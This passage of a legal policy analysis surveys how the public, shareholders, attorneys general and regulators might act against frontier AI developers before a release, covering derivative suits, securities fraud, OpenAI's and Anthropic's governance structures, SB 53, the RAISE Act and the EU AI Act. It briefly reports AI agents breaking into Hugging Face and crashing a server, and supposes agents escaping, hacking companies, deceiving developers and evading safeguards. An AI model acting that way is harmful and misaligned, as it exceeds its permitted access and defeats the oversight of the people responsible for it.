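In a private company, the shareholders are mostly founders, investors and employees. A large investor can usually raise concerns privately with the chief executive, and a public fight would reduce the value of its own stake. Employees know the most about safety problems but have the most to lose by suing. Some hold only options or promises of shares, so they aren't shareholders yet, and some start-ups have asked staff to sign away their inspection rights. A member of the public who is worried about the company's models usually can't buy shares.

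OpenAI is still private. Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) reported that it filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. By December it had delayed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

SpaceX, which includes one of the five AI businesses that the nonprofits sued, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November. SpaceX raised $75 billion and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, a worried citizen could buy a share, and with it the right to demand board records, for less than the fee for filing a federal lawsuit. Up to 20%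 of the shares on offer were for ordinary investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

But Delaware lets someone bring a derivative suit only if they owned shares when the alleged wrong took place. A person who first bought Anthropic shares on 19 November can't sue over how its board handled the break-ins earlier in 2026, though an employee who already held shares could. That employee would lose the right to sue by selling all their shares before the case ends. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. The listing therefore matters most for failures of oversight that haven't happened yet.

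Outside shareholders can rarely vote directors out. Anthropic's founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust elects most of the board. Musk held about 85% of SpaceX's votes shortly before its listing, and founders also dominate the voting at Google's parent company and Meta. Derivative suits therefore matter more, because a shareholder can bring one without winning a vote. Founder control also helps a shareholder argue that the directors aren't independent, but it's seldom enough alone. Delaware judges look for closer ties, such as a long friendship with the founder or dependence on the founder for income. The argument would be weaker still for the Anthropic directors whom the trust elects.

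### The 3% rule in Texas

In Delaware, one share is enough to bring a derivative suit. Texas changed its law in 2025 to let public companies require that the shareholders bringing one hold up to 3% of the stock, alone or together, as Sidley explains. SpaceX adopted that limit, according to Fortune (2026). Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* estimates that 3% was worth roughly $53 billion at the offering's valuation. A pension fund with $5 billion of SpaceX stock would need ten other shareholders with holdings that size to join its suit.

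The rule survived its first challenge in March 2026, when a federal judge dismissed Vladimir Gusinsky's suit against Southwest Airlines' directors, as Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) reports. The judge dismissed the case because Gusinsky owned 100 of the airline's roughly 491 million shares, far below the company's 3% threshold of nearly 15 million.

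The same Texas law requires judges to presume that directors acted properly and plaintiffs to file more detailed complaints, and it narrows inspection rights, according to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026). Its defenders have a point that suits like Gusinsky's may mainly benefit the lawyer, since someone with 100 shares gains almost nothing if the company recovers money. But a percentage threshold is a poor way to screen out such suits. Many serious investors could hold 3% of a $100 million company, which is $3 million, but in a company worth $1.77 trillion the same threshold excludes nearly everyone except Musk and a few giant asset managers. A fixed minimum, such as $1 million of stock, would discourage frivolous suits without excluding so many investors.

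### False statements about safety

Shareholders can also sue for themselves if a company lied to them. Under the main federal law against securities fraud, an investor must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that the investor traded in reliance on the statement and lost money when the truth came out. Investors in private companies can bring these claims too. But once a company is on a stock exchange, a court will usually presume that its share price reflected the lie and that everyone who bought at that price therefore relied on it. This lets thousands of investors sue as a class.

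Investors have brought these claims over safety before. Massey Energy told its investors that its mines were safer than the industry average. Its share price fell after an explosion at one of its mines, and the company settled the investors' suit for $265 million.

Securities claims, unlike nearly every other claim for damages over AI risk, don't require anyone outside the company to be hurt. Suppose the developer in the example tells investors that it has taken the $200 million precaution. A whistleblower then reveals that it hasn't, and the company's value falls by 5%, or $25 billion. Investors have already lost money, though no catastrophe has occurred. Only investors who bought shares after the lie can claim, but if they hold a tenth of the shares, their losses come to about $2.5 billion, more than twelve times the cost of the precaution.

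Fraud liability gives a developer a strong reason not to lie, but not a reason to be safe. A developer that openly says it has skipped a precaution has deceived nobody. It can also say very little, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence isn't fraud under the main federal rule, although a half-truth can be. Vague promises, such as a commitment to responsible development, seldom count as false statements.

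Warnings also protect a company, because investors who were told of a danger could hardly claim that it was hidden from them. Anthropic's filing contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including one about "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. But a company can still mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered a software flaw that had exposed users' private data, and its parent company told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed. The Ninth Circuit let the investors' suit proceed in 2021, and it later settled for $350 million. A developer would face the same argument if it warned that its models "could" evade their safeguards when its staff knew that they already had.

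SpaceX has also tried to limit these claims. Its bylaws, or internal rules, ban class actions and send most shareholder disputes to a specialised Texas court. That court can't hear claims under the main securities fraud law, which only federal courts can hear. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that the drafters intended this design to push those claims into private arbitration. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New Shareholder Arbitration Policy* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, had long discouraged mandatory arbitration terms but dropped its objection in September 2025. Delaware responded by forbidding its companies to force claims about their internal affairs into arbitration.

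Lawyers expect investors to challenge SpaceX's rules. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports a warning that the rules could backfire by exposing the company to an unmanageable number of separate arbitrations. That would require many investors with losses large enough to pursue alone. Someone who lost $500 on SpaceX shares, like the people who lost $3, probably has too little at stake to do so.

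### ClientEarth and Shell

Campaigners have also tried to use directors' duties against harm that reaches far beyond one company. ClientEarth, an environmental charity, thought the oil company Shell was moving too slowly on climate change. English directors owe their duties to the company, so the charity had to become a shareholder and argue that Shell's climate strategy would hurt the company itself, as *First of its kind “derivative action” climate case falls* explains. It held 27 shares, according to CMS's *ClientEarth’s derivative claim against directors for alleged breaches of duties*.

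An English derivative claim needs a judge's permission, and the shareholder must first show a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would justify permission if it went unanswered. The charity ClientEarth filed a derivative claim against Shell's directors in February 2023, and the High Court refused permission on paper in May and again after a hearing in July. The directors had to balance climate risk against many other considerations, and the judge found no evidence that their approach was outside the range of reasonable decisions. ClientEarth also wanted the court to order the directors to adopt a strategy that complied with their duties, but the judge thought such an order would be too vague to enforce. He doubted ClientEarth's motive and gave weight to the large majority of shareholders who had backed Shell's plans (Taylor Wessing 2023). The Court of Appeal refused to hear the case that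 November.

An AI safety group that bought 27 shares in a developer would face the same suspicion about its motive as ClientEarth did. Its best answer would be a narrower claim than ClientEarth's, which challenged a strategy that Shell's board had considered and published. If the group could show that the developer's board had never considered a particular danger, or had knowingly approved an illegal release, it wouldn't be asking the judge to choose a strategy. Joining with a pension fund that has a real financial stake would also help.

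### McRitchie and Meta

James McRitchie, the shareholder who sued Meta's directors, instead based his case on harm outside the company. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that wants investors to protect their whole portfolios, supported him, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

The invented example shows why his argument is attractive. By skipping the precaution, the developer saves $200 million but adds $50 million to its own expected damages, for a net gain of $150 million. Everyone else is $450 million worse off in expectation. An investor who owns 1% of the developer gains $1.5 million. If that investor also owns 1% of everything else that would bear the loss, those holdings lose $4.5 million. A board that served its typical shareholder, who is broadly diversified, would buy the precaution.

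In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the Delaware Court of Chancery judge objected to what that reasoning would require. Directors would have to consider how their decisions affect the whole economy and avoid activities that harm it. Any director with a large stake in the company would have a conflict of interest, and shareholders could challenge decisions that seemed to benefit the company at the economy's expense. Many ordinary decisions would fit that description. Directors may also know little about companies other than their own.

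These are good reasons to reject a general rule, but they have less force for a catastrophe. Nobody needs a model of the whole economy to see that an engineered pandemic would hurt a diversified investor. The court made no exception for such cases, but it discussed how a company could choose different duties in its charter by narrowing its purpose, limiting its powers or redefining what its directors owe. For example, a charter could forbid releasing any model that an outside tester hadn't cleared, and a shareholder could then ask a judge to enforce that ban before the release.

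## Public benefit companies and nonprofit control

A company can change its directors' duties in its charter so that they must consider harm to outsiders, and Delaware offers a standard form for this, the public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose stated in the charter. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

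### A duty that outsiders can't enforce

In the invented example, an ordinary board can refuse the $200 million precaution because the precaution would save the developer at most $50 million in expected damages. The board of a public benefit corporation can count the full $500 million of expected harm prevented, so it could buy the precaution without giving shareholders a good reason to complain.

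Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they were informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Owning the company's shares doesn't in itself make a director biased. Directors who read a risk report on an AI model, cite the model's benefits to patients and release it without a precaution would probably pass this test. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) says that neither the statute nor the courts have given directors specific guidance for when the three interests conflict.

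Under the statute, directors also owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them or because they stand to benefit from its public purpose. A member of the public who fears an engineered pandemic therefore has interests that the board must weigh, but no right to sue if the board ignores them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges this problem, explaining that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors.

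Most stockholders can't sue over the balancing either. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, between them, at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. OpenAI is still private, so its plaintiffs would need the full 2%. Its nonprofit parent's 26% stake is worth nearly $200 billion, so 2% would cost about $15 billion. If OpenAI lists its shares, the threshold will fall to $2 million. Anthropic is listed, so its threshold is already $2 million, which a pension fund could easily afford. A campaign could also reach $2 million by finding 2,000 people with $1,000 of shares each. Plaintiffs would still have to meet the usual conditions for a derivative suit. The threshold applies only to claims about balancing, so someone with a single share could still bring an ordinary oversight claim.

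Shareholders who win are unlikely to get damages. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest who fail to balance competing interests properly haven't acted in bad faith or disloyally, so an exculpation clause can protect them from paying damages. The main remedy is therefore an injunction, and a judge would probably find it easier to order the board to reconsider than to choose the right balance for it.

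The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public purpose. It doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Some companies give up public benefit status. Gadinis (2026) notes that Elon Musk's xAI was a public benefit corporation in Nevada for only about a year.

### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A charity has no shareholders, and it holds its money for a purpose that benefits the public. If everyone who might benefit could sue, the charity could spend much of that money on lawyers. American law therefore leaves enforcement mainly to the state attorney general.

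Even donors usually can't sue to enforce the terms of their gifts. In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), a foundation had paid for scholarships in medical fields, and the university later closed its nursing school and allegedly put the money into its general funds. Connecticut's Supreme Court held that the foundation couldn't sue because it hadn't reserved the right to do so. A donor who makes an enforceable agreement about the use of the money has a better chance.

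A charity's trustees or directors can sometimes sue over how it is run. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees challenge the majority's plan to stop teaching osteopathy. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), it held that a director who has started such a case can continue it after losing their seat. A court might apply Delaware law instead of California law to OpenAI's nonprofit, which has a Delaware charter. California's attorney general can also authorise a private person, called a relator, to sue on the state's behalf, but keeps control of the case.

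The attorney general can ask a judge to stop a transaction, recover misused assets or remove directors. These powers suit future harm much better than tort law does. A charity that abandons its purpose has already broken the law, so the attorney general doesn't have to wait for an injury.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in 2019. Musk, one of its founders, contributed $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2024, while running a competing AI company, he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for turning the charity into a moneymaking business. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which would let him avoid the usual rule against suits by donors.

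The case went to trial in a federal court in Oakland. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge agreed and dismissed Musk's claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but there appears to be no public report of an appeal.

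Musk had three years to sue from the time he knew, or should have known, of the breach. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk’s allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* explains that OpenAI pointed to 2017, when his direct donations stopped, and 2019, when it created its for-profit arm. Musk answered that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't learn of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, which he said removed the limits on investors' profits. The jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. It also didn't reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had forfeited his claim by trying to hire its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

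A donor who objects to a gradual change may find it hard to decide when to sue. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit still controlled the business and that investors' profits were capped. A suit over a planned release wouldn't have this timing problem, but the donor would have to show that the gift came with conditions on how OpenAI releases its models, and few donors would have written such a condition in 2015. The attorneys general weren't parties to Musk's case, so his delay shouldn't prevent them from enforcing the charity's purpose.

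### What OpenAI promised the states

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan under which its nonprofit would have owned a large stake in the business but no longer controlled it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, had authority over the change. After talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. That September, after several young ChatGPT users had died, the two attorneys general warned OpenAI that its charitable mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce it (MLex, *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs*, 2025).

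The restructuring went ahead in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has only 26% of the company's shares but appoints all its directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the main promises about safety:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must decide by the mission alone and disregard "the pecuniary interests of stockholders" and all other interests.
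- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control.

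Delaware's attorney general obtained similar promises, including advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### Enforcing the promises before a release

The power to halt a release is the easiest of these promises to enforce, because the committee can use it, and already has, without going to court. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), by advocates who criticised the restructuring, quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, at Musk's trial. He said the committee had twice formally requested delays and had caused others by asking for more information, without pushback from the company.

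If the company ignored the committee, California's attorney general could sue in San Francisco Superior Court, which the memorandum names for disputes. The judge would only have to decide whether the committee had refused approval, which is far simpler than deciding whether the model was dangerous. But if the committee approved a dangerous release, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the committee's members had neglected the nonprofit's mission. Nobody outside the nonprofit and the two attorneys general would have a clear right to challenge the approval.

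The promise to consider only the mission is harder to enforce. In the invented example, a board under this rule couldn't skip the precaution just so the company would gain $150 million. But a director could argue that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals to benefit humanity, and that this requires an early release. The attorney general would then have to prove that the argument was a cover for profit. Internal messages might show this, though probably not before the release.

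Large shareholders might also be able to enforce the rule. They could argue that the rule replaces the balancing duty on safety questions, so the 2% threshold in section 367 doesn't apply. No court appears to have considered this argument. The charter also protects directors from any liability for following the rule, including when they put safety before profit.

The 21-day notice helps least, because it covers changes to OpenAI's governance, not new models. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and more often if needed, so the office's lawyers can ask about upcoming releases. But OpenAI could test and release a model between quarterly meetings. Requiring 21 days' notice before any release that OpenAI rates as high-risk would give the attorney general time to seek an injunction, though OpenAI would have to agree to this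 requirement.

A model can also do harm before its release, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity by the agents to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The committee oversees model development, so it could have considered these decisions, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings.

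The committee may also lack the means to find out for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 there was no public evidence that they had their own staff. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, although OpenAI had promised that by late October at least one more director would serve only the nonprofit. The contract that gives the committee its approval right isn't public. The public therefore depends on the attorneys general to check whether OpenAI is keeping its promises, though none of this proves that it has broken them.

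California's attorney general has reasons to be cautious about confronting OpenAI. The company's first promise in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in the state, and the memorandum also mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. A lawsuit that delayed an important model could put some of that at risk.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, but a trust holds a single special share that lets its trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. In its share-offering document, Anthropic describes the trustees as independent and financially disinterested, and says that the trust should help the company balance its goals responsibly. The trustees can't veto a release. If they thought one was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them in time to stop it.

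The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request information from the company, but Anthropic can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman 2023), written by outside lawyers who helped the company design the trust, explains that its terms can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The trust is therefore answerable in court to the people it is supposed to restrain. Delaware's statute on trusts of this kind covers noncharitable purposes, so an attorney general probably can't supervise the trust as a charity.

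A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has called this a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, while Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". Mowshowitz concludes from the share-offering document that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders' special share also lets its holders elect every director whom the trust doesn't choose, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. That share disappears once the group holding it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no end date.

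The trust's expertise has also changed. One of its first five trustees was Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety. In October 2026 one seat was empty, and the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They could hire experts to assess a model, but in a dispute with Anthropic's researchers they would have to decide whose experts to believe.

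### Do these forms protect the public or the directors?

Defenders of these structures can point to Kolter's two delays, which slowed the company without a lawsuit. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Directors of a company with a public benefit charter also can't use the excuse that the law requires them to put profit first.

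But a nonprofit's legal control may not survive pressure from investors and staff. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal power to fire Altman in November 2023, but employees threatened to leave and he was back within a week. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes his return to Microsoft and to a workforce that OpenAI couldn't replace, and suggests that the company may already have drifted substantially from its original commitments.

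Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry, that people who answer to nobody may do too much and defeat their own purpose. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors decided in 2021 to stop its Israeli licensee from selling its ice cream. Unilever, which owned Ben & Jerry's, responded by giving the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter see a similar pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and several researchers with a reputation for caring about safety left to start rival companies.

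Two failures are too few to show that independent control usually backfires. Giving investors a way to remove the people in control, as Anthropic has done, also weakens the protection when it matters most, because investors have the most to lose when a very profitable model is too dangerous to release. Fried and Reiter argue more convincingly that such controls at one or two companies achieve little if competitors take the business they turn down.

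A LexBlog post compares how Anthropic and OpenAI handled the Defense Department's demands in February 2026. Anthropic resisted them at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which has the more elaborate corporate structure, did not visibly do so. The post attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader rather than to corporate form. One dispute isn't enough to establish that, but the law is consistent with it, because directors of a public benefit corporation are free to be cautious and face little legal risk if they aren't.

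These forms therefore help the public mainly by protecting directors who already want to put safety first. OpenAI's promises go further, because an attorney general can enforce them without owning shares or showing that anyone has been hurt. But an attorney general who isn't told about a dangerous model before its release can't use that power in time.

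## Laws and proposals that allow action before release

OpenAI's promises bind only OpenAI, and the two states could obtain them only because the company wanted to restructure. A statute can put similar duties on every developer and let someone enforce them before anyone is hurt. The table compares six laws, including one that never took effect.

| Law | Who may act | What triggers action | Remedy before harm |
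|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Attorney general | Breach of safety duties, including release despite an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Injunction, and penalties if the breach created an imminent threat to public safety |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Attorney general; safety staff who suffer retaliation | Missing or false safety documents, an unreported incident, or a breach of the developer's own framework | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation; a court order protecting the employee |
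| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Attorney general and a new state office | Much the same as SB 53 | Penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act (Commission powers over general-purpose models since August 2026) | European Commission | Breach of the developer's duties, or serious evidence of systemic risk | Order to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model; fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
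| EU Representative Actions Directive | Approved consumer bodies | Breach of the AI Act that harms or may harm consumers collectively | Injunction |
| EU Product Liability Directive (national laws due by 9 December 2026) | Injured people | Damage from a defective product | None |

### California and New York

Of the three state measures, only SB 1047 would have let an official stop a release because the model was too dangerous. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. In the invented example, the attorney general could have asked a judge to block the release until the developer took the $200 million precaution. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, regardless of how they were used, and could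 give the public a false sense of security. He had a point, since a small model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a large chatbot.

A year later he signed SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as a milder successor. It requires a large developer to write a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the release (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But it sets no limit on acceptable risk. The developer in the example would break no rule by leaving out the precaution unless it had promised to take it. Even then, the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation, or 0.5% of what the precaution costs. The developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

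Before passing the bill, the legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Losing control of a model now counts only if somebody dies or is injured, which is a serious gap in a law meant to provide early warnings. If an agent escapes and hacks a company without injuring anyone, the developer may not have to report it, unless the agent deceived the developer to get around its controls and thereby showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

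The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had raised unusual cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". Disputes like this depend on how to interpret the company's own framework, so a developer faces less legal risk if it writes a vague one.

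The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, is less strict and follows SB 53 much more closely. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

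Unlike California, New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules for frontier developers (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law firm Davis Polk says the office will enforce some of the duties and the attorney general will enforce others. An office with its own staff and rulemaking power can respond to a new danger without waiting for the legislature.

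### The European Union

The AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers over general-purpose models. The developer of a model with "systemic risk" must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes such risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

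The fines are also large enough to affect a developer's decision. If the developer in the example had a turnover of $40 billion, it could be fined $1.2 billion. Even ignoring any damages it might owe, it would expect to save money by taking the precaution if it thought the chance of a fine was above one in six.

The act is weak before release because it mostly excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A developer can therefore argue that the Commission has no authority over a model that only its own staff use. But a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which may be before training ends, so the Commission can learn about a model early even if it can't yet order anything.

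The new Product Liability Directive allows claims only after harm has occurred. It treats software as a product, makes developers strictly liable for defects, and lets judges presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it too hard for the victim to prove. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychiatric illness), property damage and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover a risk of harm or a purely financial loss.

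A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault and obtain a developer's records. The Commission abandoned it in early 2025. It too was about compensating people for damage, so its withdrawal did little to reduce the options for acting before a release.

The Representative Actions Directive may give consumer bodies a better option. It lets organisations approved by a member state go to court over breaches of listed EU laws, and Article 110 of the AI Act added the AI Act to that list. To get an injunction, an organisation doesn't have to show that any consumer has suffered a loss or that the company was negligent. In principle, the directive therefore removes the obstacles of both standing and damage.

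But a developer of general-purpose models could make a strong argument that a national court can't enforce the AI Act's chapter on those models at a charity's request, because Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce it. A consumer body could reply that Article 110 covers the whole act without exceptions, and that a court deciding a civil claim isn't supervising anyone. No court appears to have settled this. Until one does, it is safer for consumer bodies to rely on other parts of the act, such as its ban on manipulative AI systems.

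### Who should be able to enforce a safety law?

Legislators can leave enforcement to officials or let private people sue as well. Officials can weigh everyone's interests, including those of people who benefit from the model, and apply one policy to all developers. They are also less likely than a law firm to sue for a quick settlement. But they may lack money or expertise, or may not want to confront a large employer. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is adding expertise by building up an AI oversight programme within his office, according to the Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

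SB 53 seems to rely on public enforcement, because only the attorney general can recover its penalties. But it states that it doesn't limit remedies under existing law, which would include the Unfair Competition Law the four nonprofits are using. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim under that law even though Congress had repealed the right to sue under the federal statute the bank had allegedly violated. A nonprofit with standing under *Aetna* could therefore ask a judge to order a developer to follow its own safety framework. The developer would argue that the legislature wanted only the attorney general to enforce SB 53. The nonprofit has the better reading, since the attorney general's exclusive power covers only the penalties. This may be the most promising unused route in California to a court order before a release.

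### The model of environmental citizen suits

Congress has often let private people enforce environmental laws. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, anyone affected by a violation can sue the polluter, usually after giving 60 days' notice. Phillis (2026) explains in *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’* that the government can stop the suit by adequately pursuing the case itself. If it doesn't, a judge can order the polluter to comply and to pay fines to the US Treasury. The Harvard law professor Richard Lazarus told Phillis that Congress wanted private enforcement because the government has limited resources and is sometimes the polluter.

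A plaintiff in these cases has to show that the company exceeded its permit, but doesn't have to prove negligence or that the pollution made anyone ill. An AI law could likewise require a particular test and let citizens sue if a developer planned to release a model without running it. The judge wouldn't have to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

Citizens still need standing to sue in federal court. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court found sufficient injury where residents had stopped swimming and fishing in a South Carolina river because they reasonably feared a company's mercury discharges, even though the trial judge had found no proven harm to the environment. Those residents had an obvious connection with the river. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic has no similar connection to the threat, so a hospital whose network an escaped AI agent has already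 probed would be a much better plaintiff.

The Supreme Court held in *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987) that the Clean Water Act doesn't allow citizen suits over violations that are entirely in the past. Under a similar rule, a developer that skipped a test before release could argue that its violation ended on release day. An AI statute could avoid this by making it illegal to keep offering an untested model. It would also need a notice period much shorter than the Act's 60 days, given how often developers release models.

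In 2026 opponents began challenging citizen suits themselves. They argue that the Constitution gives the president and federal agencies the power to decide how to enforce federal law, so Congress can't give that power to private groups. Phillis reports that four federal cases raising the issue were pending in August. In one, the Pacific Legal Foundation represents Springfield, a small Tennessee town accused of letting sewage into a creek. In another, Elon Musk's xAI wants to end a suit by the NAACP, a civil rights group, over gas turbines that allegedly power a data centre without permits. The Trump administration supports xAI and says that cutting the data centre's power would harm national security.

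Many experts doubt the argument, because private people have enforced public laws throughout American history. David Adelman, a law professor in Texas, told Phillis that he once would have given it almost no chance, but that it was "not implausible" with the current Supreme Court. The risk is serious enough to consider when drafting a federal AI law. The Springfield lawyers object especially to fines paid to the Treasury, so a law that let citizens seek only injunctions might be safer.

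A state law enforced in state court avoids both problems, because neither Article III nor the president's control over federal enforcement applies there. California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals, is an example. Anyone can sue in the public interest without having been exposed, a judge can stop someone who "threatens to violate" the law, and the plaintiff keeps a quarter of any penalty. But private enforcers send thousands of notices a year, many of them about trivial amounts of a chemical, and businesses often pay to settle. An AI law could limit such claims by covering only the largest developers and by not giving plaintiffs a share of the penalties.

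### Making individuals sign

Other proposals focus on the people inside the company. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify that its financial reports are accurate and that they have evaluated its internal controls. An executive who wilfully signs a false certification can go to prison for up to 20 years.

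An AI version would require the chief executive and the head of safety to sign a statement before each major release, certifying that the company had run the required tests, reported the results accurately, put the promised safeguards in place and told the board about any serious disagreement. A regulator would receive the statement and could investigate it. The company could not proceed with the release without both signatures, and anyone who knowingly signed a false statement could be fined or prosecuted. SB 1047 contained a weaker requirement, an annual compliance statement signed by a senior executive.

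Prosecutors may find it hard to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 even though several of his finance chiefs had admitted to the fraud. Certification probably helps more before any prosecution, when an executive who has to sign asks subordinates to confirm their parts in writing. If a safety researcher refuses to confirm, the refusal creates a record that the chief executive can't easily overlook.

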